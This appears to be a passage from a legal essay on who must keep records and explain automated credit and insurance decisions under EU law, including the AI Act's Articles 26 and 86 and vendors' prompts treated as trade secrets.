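The laws place this burden on different organisations. In CK's case, the phone operator refused the contract, but the dispute concerned the duties of the credit agency, which had made the calculation. The agency therefore had both the duty and the evidence. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the organisation that used the system must give the person an explanation on request, although Article 26 requires it to keep only the logs under its control.

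Supervisors of financial markets have been stricter about outside suppliers. Ren and colleagues note that the EU's markets regulator holds investment firms fully responsible for trading algorithms they obtain from others. They add that older record-keeping rules could rely on an algorithm's logic being written down somewhere and on the same version behaving the same way each time.

The insurer can close much of the gap in advance by requiring the vendor to hand over the full prompt for each decision and to rerun disputed claims on request. If the vendor objects that its prompt is a trade secret, a court or regulator could examine it in private as a compromise, following the approach in C-203/22, as long as the vendor has kept it.

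If the records no longer exist, a handler can still decide the claim again and give the real reasons for the new decision. In the new letter, the insurer should admit that it can't establish why the system refused the claim the first time.
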